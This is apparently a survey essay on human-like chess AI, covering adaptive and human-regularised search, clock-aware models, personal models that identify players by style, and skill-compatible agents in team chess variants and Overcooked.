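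Adaptive search fixed this against players rated 2500 by adding almost 400 points to Allie's strength. It also added about 60 points against players rated 1100, which made Allie slightly too strong for them.

Some of the remaining error may be chance. If the games were spread evenly over the five systems and eight rating groups, each combination would have about 187 games. With so few, even a perfectly calibrated system would show a mean error of roughly 20 points, which is too little to explain the difference between 127 and 49.

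The conditions of play also make the results less certain. According to Lichess' call for participants, *Play against @AllieTheChessBot, yet another human-like chess bot*, Allie accepted only casual games, which do not affect a player's rating. It also changed its configuration after every game, and the organisers asked people to play three. People knew they were facing a bot and had no rating points to lose, so they may have tried less hard than in the games that produced their ratings.

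### Search in proportion to thinking time

Allie's adaptive search relies on a prediction of how long a person would think. The network learns three outputs from human games: the policy, the number of seconds a player will spend on the move, and the result of the game, from −1 for a win by Black to +1 for a win by White. It treats resigning as a possible move. In tests on recorded games, it resigned in 86.4% of the positions where people had resigned and in 0.1% of the others.

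The number of simulations in each position follows a simple rule:

number of simulations = c × predicted thinking time, rounded down

Zhang and colleagues chose the constant c so that Allie ran an average of 50 simulations per move, the number that the fixed-search version ran on every move. If people thought for an average of 5 seconds, c would be 10. Allie would then run 10 simulations for an obvious recapture that takes people 1 second and 150 for a decision that takes them 15 seconds.

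The two versions therefore did the same amount of computation on average, but the adaptive one performed 210 points better against players rated 2500. A likely reason is that fixed search uses simulations on moves that need no thought and has too few left for the positions that decide the game. Both versions matched human moves 55.9% of the time, so a test of prediction alone would have shown no difference.

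Search matters most at high ratings because strong players calculate. A network without search can learn that strong players often sacrifice a piece in a certain kind of position, but it does not check whether the sacrifice works in the current position. A player rated 2038 who had beaten the version without search said its lost piece "seemed to come out of nowhere" and described the loss as a bad sacrifice rather than a missed tactic. Beginners often make unsound moves of this kind, so a bot that makes them is not out of place at their level.

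The value estimates that guide the search also come only from human games. They predicted game results about as well as the evaluations of Stockfish, a strong engine, and sometimes better, perhaps because Allie, unlike Stockfish, takes the players' ratings as input.

### Search that stays close to human play

Search made the original Maia predict human moves less accurately, but Jacob and colleagues showed that this was because the search used a standard engine's settings. When they kept the search closer to the human policy, it improved both playing strength and prediction.

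The idea is to reward a good expected result and subtract a penalty for departing from what people do. The model chooses new probabilities for the moves so as to maximise

expected value − λ × distance from the human policy

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each move, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the human one, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. It is zero when the two policies are the same. The number λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty.

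At the best compromise, shifting a little probability from one move to another brings no gain. This requires value − λ × log(new probability / human probability) to be equal for all moves, which leads to a short formula:

new probability ∝ human probability × e^(value / λ)

The sign ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose people choose among three moves with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, search gives those moves values of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.50, and λ is 0.1.

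| Move | Human probability | Value | e^(value / 0.1) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.40 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.55 | 244.7 | 73.4 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.50 | 148.4 | 14.8 | 0.12 |

Move B becomes the most likely because it is the best move and many people already consider it. Move C is better than A but remains less likely, since few people think of it. If λ were 1, the probabilities would stay near the human ones, at about 0.57, 0.33 and 0.10. If λ were 0.01, the model would play B more than 99% of the time.

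Monte Carlo tree search only approximates this compromise, and it measures the distance between the policies in the opposite direction. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form mattered little. Allie's search keeps λ constant as the number of simulations changes, so extra simulations in a difficult position do not reduce the weight it gives to human play.

Jacob's team tested the method on three Maia networks with 50 simulations per move. The table shows the share of human moves each network predicted for players at the level it was trained on. "Best" is the setting with the highest accuracy, and "loosest" is the one with the weakest pull towards the human policy.

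| Network | No search | Search, best setting | Search, loosest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

The gain was negligible at 1100 and about one point at 1900, where a looser setting also worked best. This fits the idea that stronger players respond to smaller differences between moves.

The effect on strength was much greater. With some search settings, Maia 1900 won more than 90% of its games in 1,000-game matches against the same network without search, and still predicted people better. By Elo's formula, a score of 90% corresponds to a lead of about 380 points. Adding that much to a bot could make it too strong instead of too weak, so the setting that predicts best may not give the right strength. The researchers played no games against people to check.

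The method also works in other games. In Go, search raised the accuracy of a model of professional players from 57.8% to 58.5%. In Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time, a related algorithm predicted human moves about as well as plain imitation and scored 1.4 times as much.

### Playing under time pressure

People play worse in online games when their clock runs low. *ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) used Stockfish to check 100,000 moves from blitz games. People lost at least 200 centipawns on 8.5% of their moves when they had more than two minutes left, and on 15.0% when they had less than five seconds.

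Most models of human play cannot reproduce this decline. Maia-3's training data excludes positions in which players were short of time, and the original Allie was given the game's time limit but not the time remaining. A model that isn't given the time remaining learns an average of calm and hurried play, so it should play too weakly when there is plenty of time and too strongly when there is little.

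ChessMimic takes the player's remaining time as an input. It has a separate set of small networks for each of 14 rating bands, and each set predicts the move, the thinking time and the result of the game. To test the effect of the clock, Johnson took 2,800 positions and changed only the remaining time given to the network. Reducing it from 120 seconds to one second raised the expected loss per move from 88 to 116 centipawns, with an increase in all 14 bands.

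This shows that the network learned to play worse when short of time, but not whether its play worsens as much as people's does. The human figures come from different positions at different stages of the game, and positions in time trouble may be harder regardless of the clock.

Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, compared people and models on the same positions. They took Maia-3's design and added four tokens that hold the time limit, each player's remaining time and the pace of the last eight moves. They trained one model with this information and an almost identical one without it, then sampled moves from both. The table shows how often people and models blundered when the player had less than 5% of the starting time left.

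| Who chose the move | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| People | 11.6% |
| Model with the true clock | 11.4% |
| Model without a clock | 9.5% |
| Model with the clock falsely set to ample time | 9.0% |

The last row is the best evidence that the clock itself makes the difference. With the same network on the same boards, changing only the timing information lowered the blunder rate by more than a fifth.

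The average size of the errors matched too. People's moves lost 60 centipawns on average when they had plenty of time and 136 when they had almost none. With almost no time left, the model with a clock was within 1.4 centipawns of the human average, while the model without a clock lost 14.9 centipawns less than people did. As expected, the model without a clock also played slightly worse than people when there was plenty of time.

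A model can have the right blunder rate and still blunder in the wrong positions. Adding the clock helped less here, raising move-matching accuracy by 0.7 percentage points overall and by 2.5 points, to 59.1%, in severe time trouble. Dziwniel and Lu trained each of the two models for the full period only once and did not let them play against people. Their results show that individual moves are of the right quality, but not that a bot built this way would score 50% against the players it imitates.

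Giving a bot the clock time also helps it move at a believable pace. In severe time trouble, people took 1.2 seconds per move. The model with a clock predicted 1.3 seconds and the one without predicted 3.1, a pace that would lose many games on time. Giving the model the player's chosen move also reduced the average error, from 3.75 to 2.33 seconds. A forced recapture takes less thought than a risky sacrifice, even in the same position. Allie predicts one time for the whole position, and players in its trial complained that it sometimes took too long when only one move made sense.

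Giving a model the clock as an input does not guarantee that it will predict thinking times well. The correlation between predicted and actual thinking times was 0.41 for ChessMimic and 0.70 for Allie. Johnson suggests that ChessMimic's correlation is lower partly because each of its networks is trained on only one narrow rating band and cannot learn from how stronger and weaker players differ in their use of time.

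ChessMimic's levels may also be too close together. In a 1,000-game match between its networks for players rated about 1200 and about 2000, the networks' ratings ended up about 650 points apart, although the players they imitate are about 800 apart.

### The best predictor had the worst strength

In the October 2026 comparison, Marcus also graded the three models from 0 to 100 on how well they match human strength.

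| | Chessbook-1 | Maia-3 | Allie 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting moves | 96 | 85 | 99 |
| Matching strength | 81 | 56 | 48 |
| Play in time scrambles | 84 | 57 | 99 |
| Predicting thinking time | 98 | none | 73 |

Allie 2.0 was the best at predicting moves but the worst at matching strength. According to Marcus, Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings, as expected from the averaging effect, and Allie 2.0 deviates from the right strength at both ends of the rating scale.

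Marcus built Chessbook-1 to be a sparring partner, and it leads in the two categories that matter most for that purpose, so the choice of tests may have favoured it. Allie 2.0's grade of 48 cannot be compared with the 49-point error that the original Allie achieved with adaptive search, because the grades are not rating points.

### Adjusting to the player

Many games adjust their difficulty to suit the player, which is called dynamic difficulty adjustment. The system needs an estimate of the player's level and a way to match the difficulty to it. Allie could take the estimate from Lichess, but a newcomer has no reliable rating, so a system has to start with a guess and revise it.

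The simplest method estimates a player's level from game results. Suppose a newcomer's true level is 1300, but the system assumes 1500 and always supplies an opponent at that level. By Elo's formula, the newcomer will score about 0.24 points per game instead of the expected 0.5. If the system updates ratings as FIDE does, with a constant of 20, its estimate falls by only about 5 points per game at first, and the newcomer faces a long run of defeats. A constant of 100 would correct the estimate five times as fast, but a single win by a correctly rated player against an equal opponent would then raise that player's estimate by 50 points.

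The moves contain more information than the result. Johnson cites a model by Omori and Tadepalli that estimates a player's rating from the moves and clock readings, with an average error of about 182 points. This estimate is too rough for a final rating but could improve on a blind first guess.

Adjusting to results can also make up for poor calibration. If a bot set to 1500 plays like a 1400, the player keeps winning and the system raises the setting until the games are even. This works only within the bot's range. Allie without search played at about 2260 even when it was set to 2500 and always chose its top move, so adjusting the rating input is unlikely to give a grandmaster an even game. A bot can also be evenly matched with a player without making humanlike moves.

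Allie's trial provides only partial evidence on whether players enjoy a matched opponent more. In the survey after each game, 38.6% of players strongly agreed that Allie was enjoyable to play, compared with 27.5% for Maia. For "humanlike", the figures were 28.9% and 24.8%. Both bots generally adapted to the player's rating, so these differences don't measure the effect of adapting. Measuring that effect would require randomly assigning people to matched and unmatched opponents. The experiment could also record how long people keep playing and whether they mind when the system lets them win.

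One comment from the trial suggests that players notice when an opponent seems to be letting them win. A player rated 1139 had found Lichess's weakened Stockfish bizarre and wondered whether its worst moves were "calculated blunders". The player wrote that a novice might overlook an attack on two pieces at once but would at least try to save the queen.

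## Do these models capture one person, or the way people reason?

Two chess players can both be rated 1500 and have different weaknesses. One may attack well and misplay endings, while the other does the reverse. A model given only their rating makes the same predictions for both, so a coach who relied on it would prepare lessons for an average 1500-rated player.

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) instead trained networks to predict the moves of particular players. They had expected the differences between individuals to be too small to improve predictions much.

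### Training on one player's games

They used fine-tuning, which continues a trained network's training on a smaller, more specific set of data. They started every personal model from Maia 1900 and trained it for 30,000 more steps on 80% of one player's blitz games. Starting from a Maia network closer to the player's own rating made little difference.

The main test covered 400 players who had each played at least 20,000 games, with smaller samples of less active players for comparison. It left out each side's first five moves. The table shows how often each model predicted the player's move.

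| Games by the player | Nearest Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, personal models predicted moves less accurately than Maia, probably because they overfitted to the small sample. With 20,000 or more, they were four to five percentage points more accurate than Maia. Memorised positions cannot explain this gain, because the personal models were still ahead at the fifteenth move, by which point almost none of the test positions had occurred in the training games. They also predicted both good moves and blunders better than Maia did. Early attempts to model grandmasters brought no comparable gain.

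Few people play enough games for this method. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

### Recognising players by their moves

Personal models can also identify an unknown player. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 models on 100 games by one of the players and chose the model that predicted the most moves correctly. That model belonged to the right player 98% of the time. Accuracy fell to 95% when they excluded the first five moves by each side, and to 55% when they excluded the first 15.

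A small advantage in accuracy is enough because it adds up over many moves. Suppose the 100 games contain 3,000 moves by the player. If the right model predicts 55% of them and a wrong one predicts 50%, their expected totals are 1,650 and 1,500 correct predictions. Chance typically shifts each total by only about 27, so a wrong model rarely predicts more moves correctly than the right one.

The method identified 98.9% of players correctly from their blunders alone, compared with 98.3% from all their moves. This suggests that people's mistakes are distinctive enough to identify them. The researchers go further and conclude that mistakes are the most distinctive moves, but the difference amounts to two or three players out of 400, so the weaker conclusion is safer.

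Training a network for every candidate is impractical when there are thousands. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a single network that turns each game into a list of 512 numbers. They trained it with a technique adapted from recognising speakers by voice, which brings the lists for one player's games closer together and moves different players' lists apart. A player's signature is the average of the lists from 100 games. To identify someone, the system computes a signature from their games and finds the closest one on file.

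Among 2,844 candidates, the method identified the right player 98% of the time from whole games and 86% of the time when the first 15 moves were left out. The lower figure is the better measure of style, because many players repeat memorised openings. A simple comparison of the first five moves identified the right player 93% of the time.

The network was about as accurate with players it had not trained on. It identified 93% of players when all the candidates were rated close to 1900, so it was not relying on ratings alone, although there were presumably fewer candidates. Accuracy fell to 54% with 41,184 candidates, and to 31% for top players among 2,157 of their peers. The lower accuracy for top players may be partly because the network had trained only on amateurs. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which builds a chess language model with separate components for individual grandmasters, examines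 how far their styles can be recovered from the model's moves and internal activity.

### A personal model from 20 games

Maia4All, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs far fewer games because it first learns how players differ from each other. It starts from Maia-2, which has embeddings only for rating bands. The researchers chose very active players from every band as prototypes, gave each player their own embedding, and continued training the whole network on up to about 2,500 games per prototype.

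To model a new player, a second network finds the prototypes whose moves are most similar to the player's. A weighted average of their embeddings becomes the new player's starting embedding. Training then adjusts only this embedding to fit the player's games. Because so few numbers change, the model is less likely to learn chance patterns from a small sample of games.

The researchers tested this on 110 players who were not prototypes. With 20 games from each, Maia4All predicted 53.2% of their later moves, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2. Adjusting an embedding in the original Maia-2 without the prototypes gave only 51.9%.

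Tang and colleagues call their method, Maia4All, 250 times more data-efficient because earlier personal models needed 5,000 games for a similar gain. The claim is fair for small gains, but larger gains still seem to require a lot of data. With 500 games, Maia4All reached only 53.7% accuracy, about two points above Maia-2, while the older method gained five points from 40,000 games. The two studies tested different players, so this comparison is rough. Both rely mainly on top-choice accuracy, a measure that *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises.

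### Anonymity, copies and cheating

Some chess players keep a second account to try out ideas in private. A rival with a system that recognises players by their style could link it to the main account, and *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* notes that people who want to stay anonymous would probably be surprised by how few games this takes. Maia4All's matching network picks the right player out of 1,100 with 89% accuracy from only about 20 games, although it had trained on games by those players.

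Players can partly protect themselves by changing their openings. When the researchers split one person's games as White by the first move, the two signatures were on average as far apart as those of different people. But this takes effort and means giving up familiar openings. The researchers consider chess a fairly harmless place to measure a risk that would be more serious with records of driving or phone locations.

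A model that can play like a particular person raises further problems. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) defines a mimetic model as one trained on a specific person's data to simulate what that person would do in new situations. Chess games are public, so anyone can build such a model without the player's consent or knowledge.

A player could practise against a copy of an opponent before a tournament. Serious players already study their rivals' games, but a copy would let them try a move, see the reply, take it back and try another. They could also have a strong engine search the copy for weaknesses. This would be unfair if only one player had a copy of the other, though McIlroy-Young and colleagues regard it as an open question whether using a copy works better than ordinary preparation.

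People could also lose work to copies of themselves. Some champions have charged tens of thousands of dollars for a single game, and a convincing imitation might reduce what others will pay. A copy's mistakes could also harm the person's reputation. This risk may grow as copies improve, because people who trust a model are more likely to blame its errors on the person it imitates.

Human-like play also makes cheating harder to detect. A personal model's moves are no stronger than an ordinary engine's, but they look less suspicious. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence, from a simpler game, of how hard such play is to recognise. Thirty people saw short sequences of moves and judged whether humans or a model of human play had produced them. They were right 55.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.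 But the sequences averaged only nine moves, whereas a chess site can examine hundreds of games.

Researchers claim that the main benefit of personal models is personal teaching. A coach could look for mistakes that are more probable under a player's personal model than under the general model. The player is especially prone to these mistakes and can probably learn to avoid them, since others at the same level do. A human coach could also let many students at once play against a model of the coach, and charge more for games in person.

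So far, the evidence for the risk to anonymity is stronger than the evidence for these benefits, because the researchers measured how well they could identify players but did not test whether personal models help anyone learn. Many of the benefits would go to people who agree to be modelled, so a consent requirement would preserve those benefits, but it would be difficult to enforce while the games are public.

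### Predicting a move without the thinking behind it

A model could predict nearly all of a person's moves and still arrive at them differently. People often look ahead, but Maia does not. Suppose players rated 1900 leave a rook alone because they see that taking it allows checkmate. Maia might predict this only because players at that level usually left rooks alone in similar positions. If a small change to the board removed the threat of checkmate, the players would take the rook, and Maia might not predict it.

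A network may be able to look ahead even without a search procedure. Monroe and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jenner and others that found evidence of learned look-ahead inside a Leela network. But that network had learned to play well, not to predict people, so the finding does not show that Maia looks ahead, or that it does so the way people do.

Another approach is to build the steps of human thinking into the model. Van Opheusden and colleagues did this for a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. Their model scores a position by counting weighted patterns, such as three pieces in a row. It then builds a tree of possible continuations, always extending the one that currently looks best for both sides and discarding moves with low scores. To produce human-like mistakes, it adds random noise to the scores and ignores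 some patterns at random, as a person might in a lapse of attention.

The researchers adjusted these settings separately for each of 40 people, and the model then predicted 40.8% of their moves in games not used for fitting. With settings estimated from moves alone, the model's search also partly predicted how long people took (an average correlation of 0.35) and, in a separate experiment with ten people, which squares they looked at (0.54). These two results are better evidence than the move predictions that the model resembles human thinking.

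The length of the best line in the model's tree gives an estimate of how far ahead a person plans. When 30 people practised over five sessions, their ratings rose by an average of 90 points and their estimated planning depth by about a quarter of a move per session. The researchers attribute 36 points of the rating gain to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Planning depth and attention also improved with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game.

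*Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, places it in a long debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The two may work together. Stronger players were also better at reconstructing the important patterns from memory, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that processing patterns faster leaves more time to plan.

The estimated depths of four to six moves are less certain than the finding that depth grows with practice. They are higher than participants reported, partly because the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled. A version of the model that stops earlier gives lower estimates, but depth still increases with expertise.

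Planning depth also depends on the task. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* found that people's first plans in a set of puzzles best matched a planner that looked only as far ahead as the puzzle required, from one step to eight. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) proposes a model in which people new to a game look ahead much less. Assigning one planning depth to each skill level would therefore be too simple.

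### The better predictor may explain less

*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) compared the planning model with ordinary neural networks that do not search, using almost 11 million games of four-in-a-row from the mobile app. The best network predicted 41.7% of moves, and the planning model, with the same settings for all players, predicted 34.9%.

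The network predicts better but doesn't explain how people choose, so the researchers used it to improve the planning model. When a person's move differs from the planning model's prediction, the person may have made a random slip that no model could predict. But if the network predicted the move, the planning model is probably missing something. Using this comparison, the researchers found that the planning model often discarded moves before its search could examine them, even when those moves would block an immediate loss. People rarely make this mistake. Correcting it closed about a tenth of the gap between the two models in the probabilities they gave to people's moves.

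### Inferring how much a player thinks

A standard way to model imperfect choices is to start from the true value of each option and add randomness:

probability of an action ∝ e^(β × value)

The higher β is, the more often the person chooses the best action. In this formula, the chance of a mistake depends only on how bad the mistake is. But a chess move that loses a rook immediately is easier to avoid than one that loses it five moves later.

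Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, assume instead that people search for a good action but stop after a limited amount of thinking. This hidden budget can vary from one decision to the next, so the model adds up the possibilities:

probability of a move = sum over all budgets of (probability of the budget × probability of the move with that budget)

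Suppose a short search leads to taking the poisoned rook 80% of the time, and a long search leads to taking it 5% of the time. If a group of players takes it in half of such positions, the fitted model has them using the short search 60% of the time, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5. The researchers fit the budgets to many positions at once, which is feasible because a long search produces the results of all the shorter ones along the way.

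They first tried the method on simulated agents walking through mazes, and it recovered the agents' known budgets almost exactly. The method had an advantage in this test because it assumed the same kind of search that the agents used, but nobody knows the true procedure that people use.

For chess, the budget is the number of steps in a Monte Carlo tree search. A small network that only imitated people predicted 42.1% of moves. Adding the same amount of search for everyone raised this to 43.6%, and inferring a separate range of budgets for each rating group raised it to 44.2%. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, for games against stronger opponents and for slower games, as one would expect if the budgets reflect thinking. However, they describe groups of players, and a step in the computer's search need not correspond to a step in a person's thoughts.

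In another experiment by Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, one person described one of three colours so that a partner could pick it out. Some versions of the model assumed that speakers use words literally, and others assumed that speakers consider how the listener will understand them. All versions identified the intended colour between 82.7% and 84.0% of the time, so accuracy alone cannot show how people reason.

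A person who walks towards the smaller of two rewards may prefer it, or the larger one may be further away than they can plan. A hint at the start is useful only in the second case.

### Concepts inside Maia-3

Maia-3 does not search either, but researchers can look for chess concepts in its internal activity. Monroe and colleagues trained a second network, called a transcoder, to break this activity down into 8,192 features, few of which are active at once. They interpreted each feature by looking at the positions where it was most active. Because Maia-3 processes each square as a separate token, they could also see on which squares the feature was active.

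Many features corresponded to familiar tactics, such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. These features were most active on the squares involved in the tactic. The researchers could make sense of other features only once they knew which square was involved. They published the first 20 features from each layer, which are in arbitrary order, to avoid showing only the clearest examples. They call the results preliminary.

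A feature for forks does not show that Maia-3 thinks about forks as people do. Forks affect who wins, so representing them is useful for any network that learns to play chess well. Earlier researchers also found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which learned without any human games.

The feature also doesn't show that the players being imitated notice the fork. To predict that a beginner will overlook a fork and allow it, a model may need to represent the fork itself. The same feature could raise the predicted probability of the mistake at a rating of 1100 and lower it at 1900. Researchers could test this by changing the feature's activity and checking how the predictions shift at each rating. To learn whether people use the concept, researchers would also need evidence from the players, such as whether they look at the forked pieces before moving.

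## Is a strong system a better partner when it models a weaker one?

CSSLab complained that chess engines often recommend moves that an average player cannot follow up. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tried to build strong programs without this drawback. They call a strong agent skill-compatible if a much weaker one could take over from it at any point and still do well. Such an agent has to play good moves and leave positions that a weaker partner can handle, and these aims can conflict.

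### Two team games

To measure skill-compatibility, Hamade and colleagues used two chess variants in which each side is a team of one strong and one weak player. In most of the experiments, the weak player on both teams was Maia 1100, the network that imitates players rated 1100. The strong player on one team was Leela, whose strength the researchers put at about 3050. The strong player on the other team was an agent designed to work with Maia.

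In the coin-flip game, a coin toss before each move decides whether a team's strong or weak member makes it, and the two cannot consult each other. The strong member must be ready to hand over at any time, like a self-driving car that may have to return control to its driver. The researchers used each sequence of tosses twice, with the teams swapping colours, so that lucky tosses could not favour either team.

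The other variant, hand and brain, is popular with amateurs and grandmasters. The strong "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak "hand" chooses a move with that type of piece. In the experiments, the hand drew its move at random from Maia's probabilities for those moves, so the brain could not be sure which move it would make. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that, as the brain, he often passes over the best move for one that suits his partner better.

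A made-up example shows why this can be right. Suppose the best move on the board is a knight move that gives the team a 70% chance of winning. If the brain names the knight, the hand finds that move with a probability of 0.3, and its other knight moves leave a 40% chance, so the team's overall chance is 49%. If the brain names the bishop, the hand finds the best bishop move with a probability of 0.8, for a 60% chance, and its other bishop moves leave 50%, so the overall chance is 58%.

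knight: 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40% = 49%

bishop: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%

A brain that assumes its hand will play perfectly names the knight, while one with a good model of its hand names the bishop, which raises the team's chances by nine percentage points.

### Three ways to allow for a weaker partner

The look-ahead agent, Expector, makes this calculation in every position. In hand and brain, it considers up to three likely moves for each type of piece, uses a quick Leela search to estimate the chance of winning after each one, and averages the results, weighted by Maia's probabilities.

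In the coin-flip game, the look-ahead agent compares five candidate moves. After its own move, the opponents move and then its own team moves again. Either member of each team may make the team's move, so there are four equally likely combinations. The agent simulates all four for each candidate and plays the move with the best average result. For example, an attacking move might give a 90% chance of winning if the agent continues the attack but 40% if Maia does, an average of 65%. The agent would prefer a quieter move that gives 72% and 68%, an average of 70%.

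The tree agent runs Monte Carlo tree search with Maia's policy and value estimates in place of Leela's. It mostly explores continuations that players rated 1100 would choose, so its evaluation of a position reflects what such players tend to do there. It is related to Jacob and colleagues' search method, which stays close to human play, but it is meant to work with weak players rather than imitate strong ones.

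The attuned agent starts as a copy of Leela. The researchers generated 10,000 games in which each team paired Leela with Maia, then continued Leela's training on these games. This let the network learn how positions turn out when a weak player makes some of the moves. The agent needs no separate model of its partner during play, which makes it the easiest of the three to adapt to other tasks.

### Weaker alone, stronger in a team

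The table shows how each agent scored against Leela. The look-ahead and attuned agents have a separate version for each team game, and the last column refers to their coin-flip versions.

| Strong member | Coin-flip game against Leela's team | Hand and brain against Leela's team | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead agent | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
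| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three agents' teams beat Leela's team, although Leela easily beat the agents in ordinary chess. By Elo's formula, an agent that scores 14% against Leela is about 315 rating points weaker than Leela, and a team that scores 66.5% against Leela's team is about 120 points stronger than that team. Replacing Leela with a much weaker player therefore made the team stronger.

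The last row of the table rules out a simpler explanation, that a strong member only needs to be weaker or more like its partner. Maia is identical to its Maia partner, but it was a very poor leader in both games.

A version of the attuned agent retrained only on Leela's moves, without Maia's, shows the trade-off. It scored 36.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, a large improvement, but only 52% in the coin-flip game.

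In hand and brain, Leela's guidance helped Maia only modestly, since a Maia playing alone still scored 40% against the team of Leela and Maia. The tree agent's team beat Leela's team by the same margin, 60% to 40%, so modelling the hand helped about as much as adding a superhuman brain.

### Help and traps

An agent that models weak players can help its partner by leaving positions that are easy to play, or it can set traps for the weak player on the other team. Both raise the team's score, but only helping the partner would be useful in a task without opponents.

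Hamade and colleagues first measured how much win probability each player lost per move. In the coin-flip games with the look-ahead agent, the agent lost an average of 1.37 percentage points and Leela lost 1.16. The agent's Maia partner lost 3.37 points, while Leela's lost 4.21. The two Maias were identical, so the difference of 0.84 points came from the positions they faced. The agent's own moves lost 0.21 points more than Leela's, but its team gained four times as much from the smaller losses of its Maia.

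To separate the effects of helping the partner and setting traps for the opponents, the researchers built two restricted versions of the look-ahead agent. One considered only the opponents' next move, so it could set traps but could not plan for its partner. It scored 62.5%. The other planned for its partner's next move and assumed Leela would always make the opposing move in between, so it had no reason to set traps for Maia. It scored 57%.

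Traps therefore contributed more than help did. The researchers suggest that traps are easier because they work on the next move, whereas help must still work after the opponents have moved. A doctor working with a diagnostic system has no opponent to trap, so for most practical purposes the 57% figure is a better guide than the 66.5% to what an agent gains by modelling its partner.

The tree and attuned agents relied more on gradual effects. To detect these, the researchers looked at moves by the weak players when no strong player had made either of the two preceding moves. The tree agent's partner still lost 0.56 points less per move than the Maia on the other team, and the attuned agent's partner lost 0.37 points less. These agents apparently steered the game towards positions that suited their own side. The look-ahead agent, which plans only two moves beyond its own, did not produce this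 lasting benefit.

In hand and brain, a team can win more often even though its weaker member is choosing worse moves, so the team's score can be a misleading way to judge a partner. The researchers compared each move by the hand with the one it would have made without a brain. The look-ahead agent's choice of piece improved its hand's moves by an average of 0.3 points, while the tree agent's choice made them 0.2 points worse, even though the tree agent had the best team score. Its advantage seems to have come from the opponents' mistakes. When the tree agent redirected its hand to the move the agent had selected, the opponents lost 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 points when Leela did the same.

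### When the partner is someone else

In these experiments, the agents either had an exact model of their weak partner or had trained with it. Real partners are less predictable, so Hamade and colleagues also tested the agents with partners they were not designed for.

With Maia 1900 as the weak player, a look-ahead agent designed for Maia 1100 scored 53%, while one designed for Maia 1900 scored 65.5%. Some of the other agents designed for Maia 1100 did worse than Leela, with the tree agent scoring 41.5% in the coin-flip game and the attuned agent 37.5% in hand and brain. All the agents designed for Maia 1900 scored above 50% with Maia 1100. The researchers think an agent designed for very weak players takes risks to provoke mistakes, and the risks backfire when a better player does not make those mistakes. If a partner's level is uncertain, it may be safer to overestimate it.

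The look-ahead agent also gained a small advantage when it knew only its partner's rating. It played alongside 23 networks that each imitated one person rated between 1400 and 1900, and it modelled each partner with the general Maia network closest to that person's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it beat Leela's team by a statistically significant margin with 18 of the 23 partners.

Modelling the specific person brought a much larger gain. In a separate test with models of two people, the look-ahead agent scored 57% and 53% when it used the general Maia 1900 model, and 68% and 66.5% when it used the model of the right person.

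The agents failed with a weakened Stockfish that played about as well as Maia 1100. With this partner, the look-ahead agent designed for Maia scored 44%, so Leela, which does not model a partner, would have been a better choice. An agent designed for the weakened Stockfish scored 55% with it but only 43.5% with Maia. Two players of the same strength can make such different mistakes that a model of one hurts play with the other.

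No people took part in any of these experiments, and the researchers leave tests with people to future work. The best results depend on an exact model of the partner, and nobody has an exact model of a person. Maia's top choice matches only about half of people's moves. People also get used to a partner's habits, but Maia doesn't change how it plays from one game to the next.

### Training with a copy of people

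Most of the evidence from real people comes from a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. Because the cooks act at the same time, they have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version to show that cooperation needs different training from competition. If a chess agent assumes its opponent is perfect, the opponent's mistakes can only help it, but an agent that assumes the same of a partner in a shared task may wait for help the partner doesn't give.

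Self-play also produces habits that only an agent's own copies share. In one kitchen, the cooks walk around a ring-shaped corridor and block each other unless they go in the same direction. The self-play agents usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while their partner filled the other.

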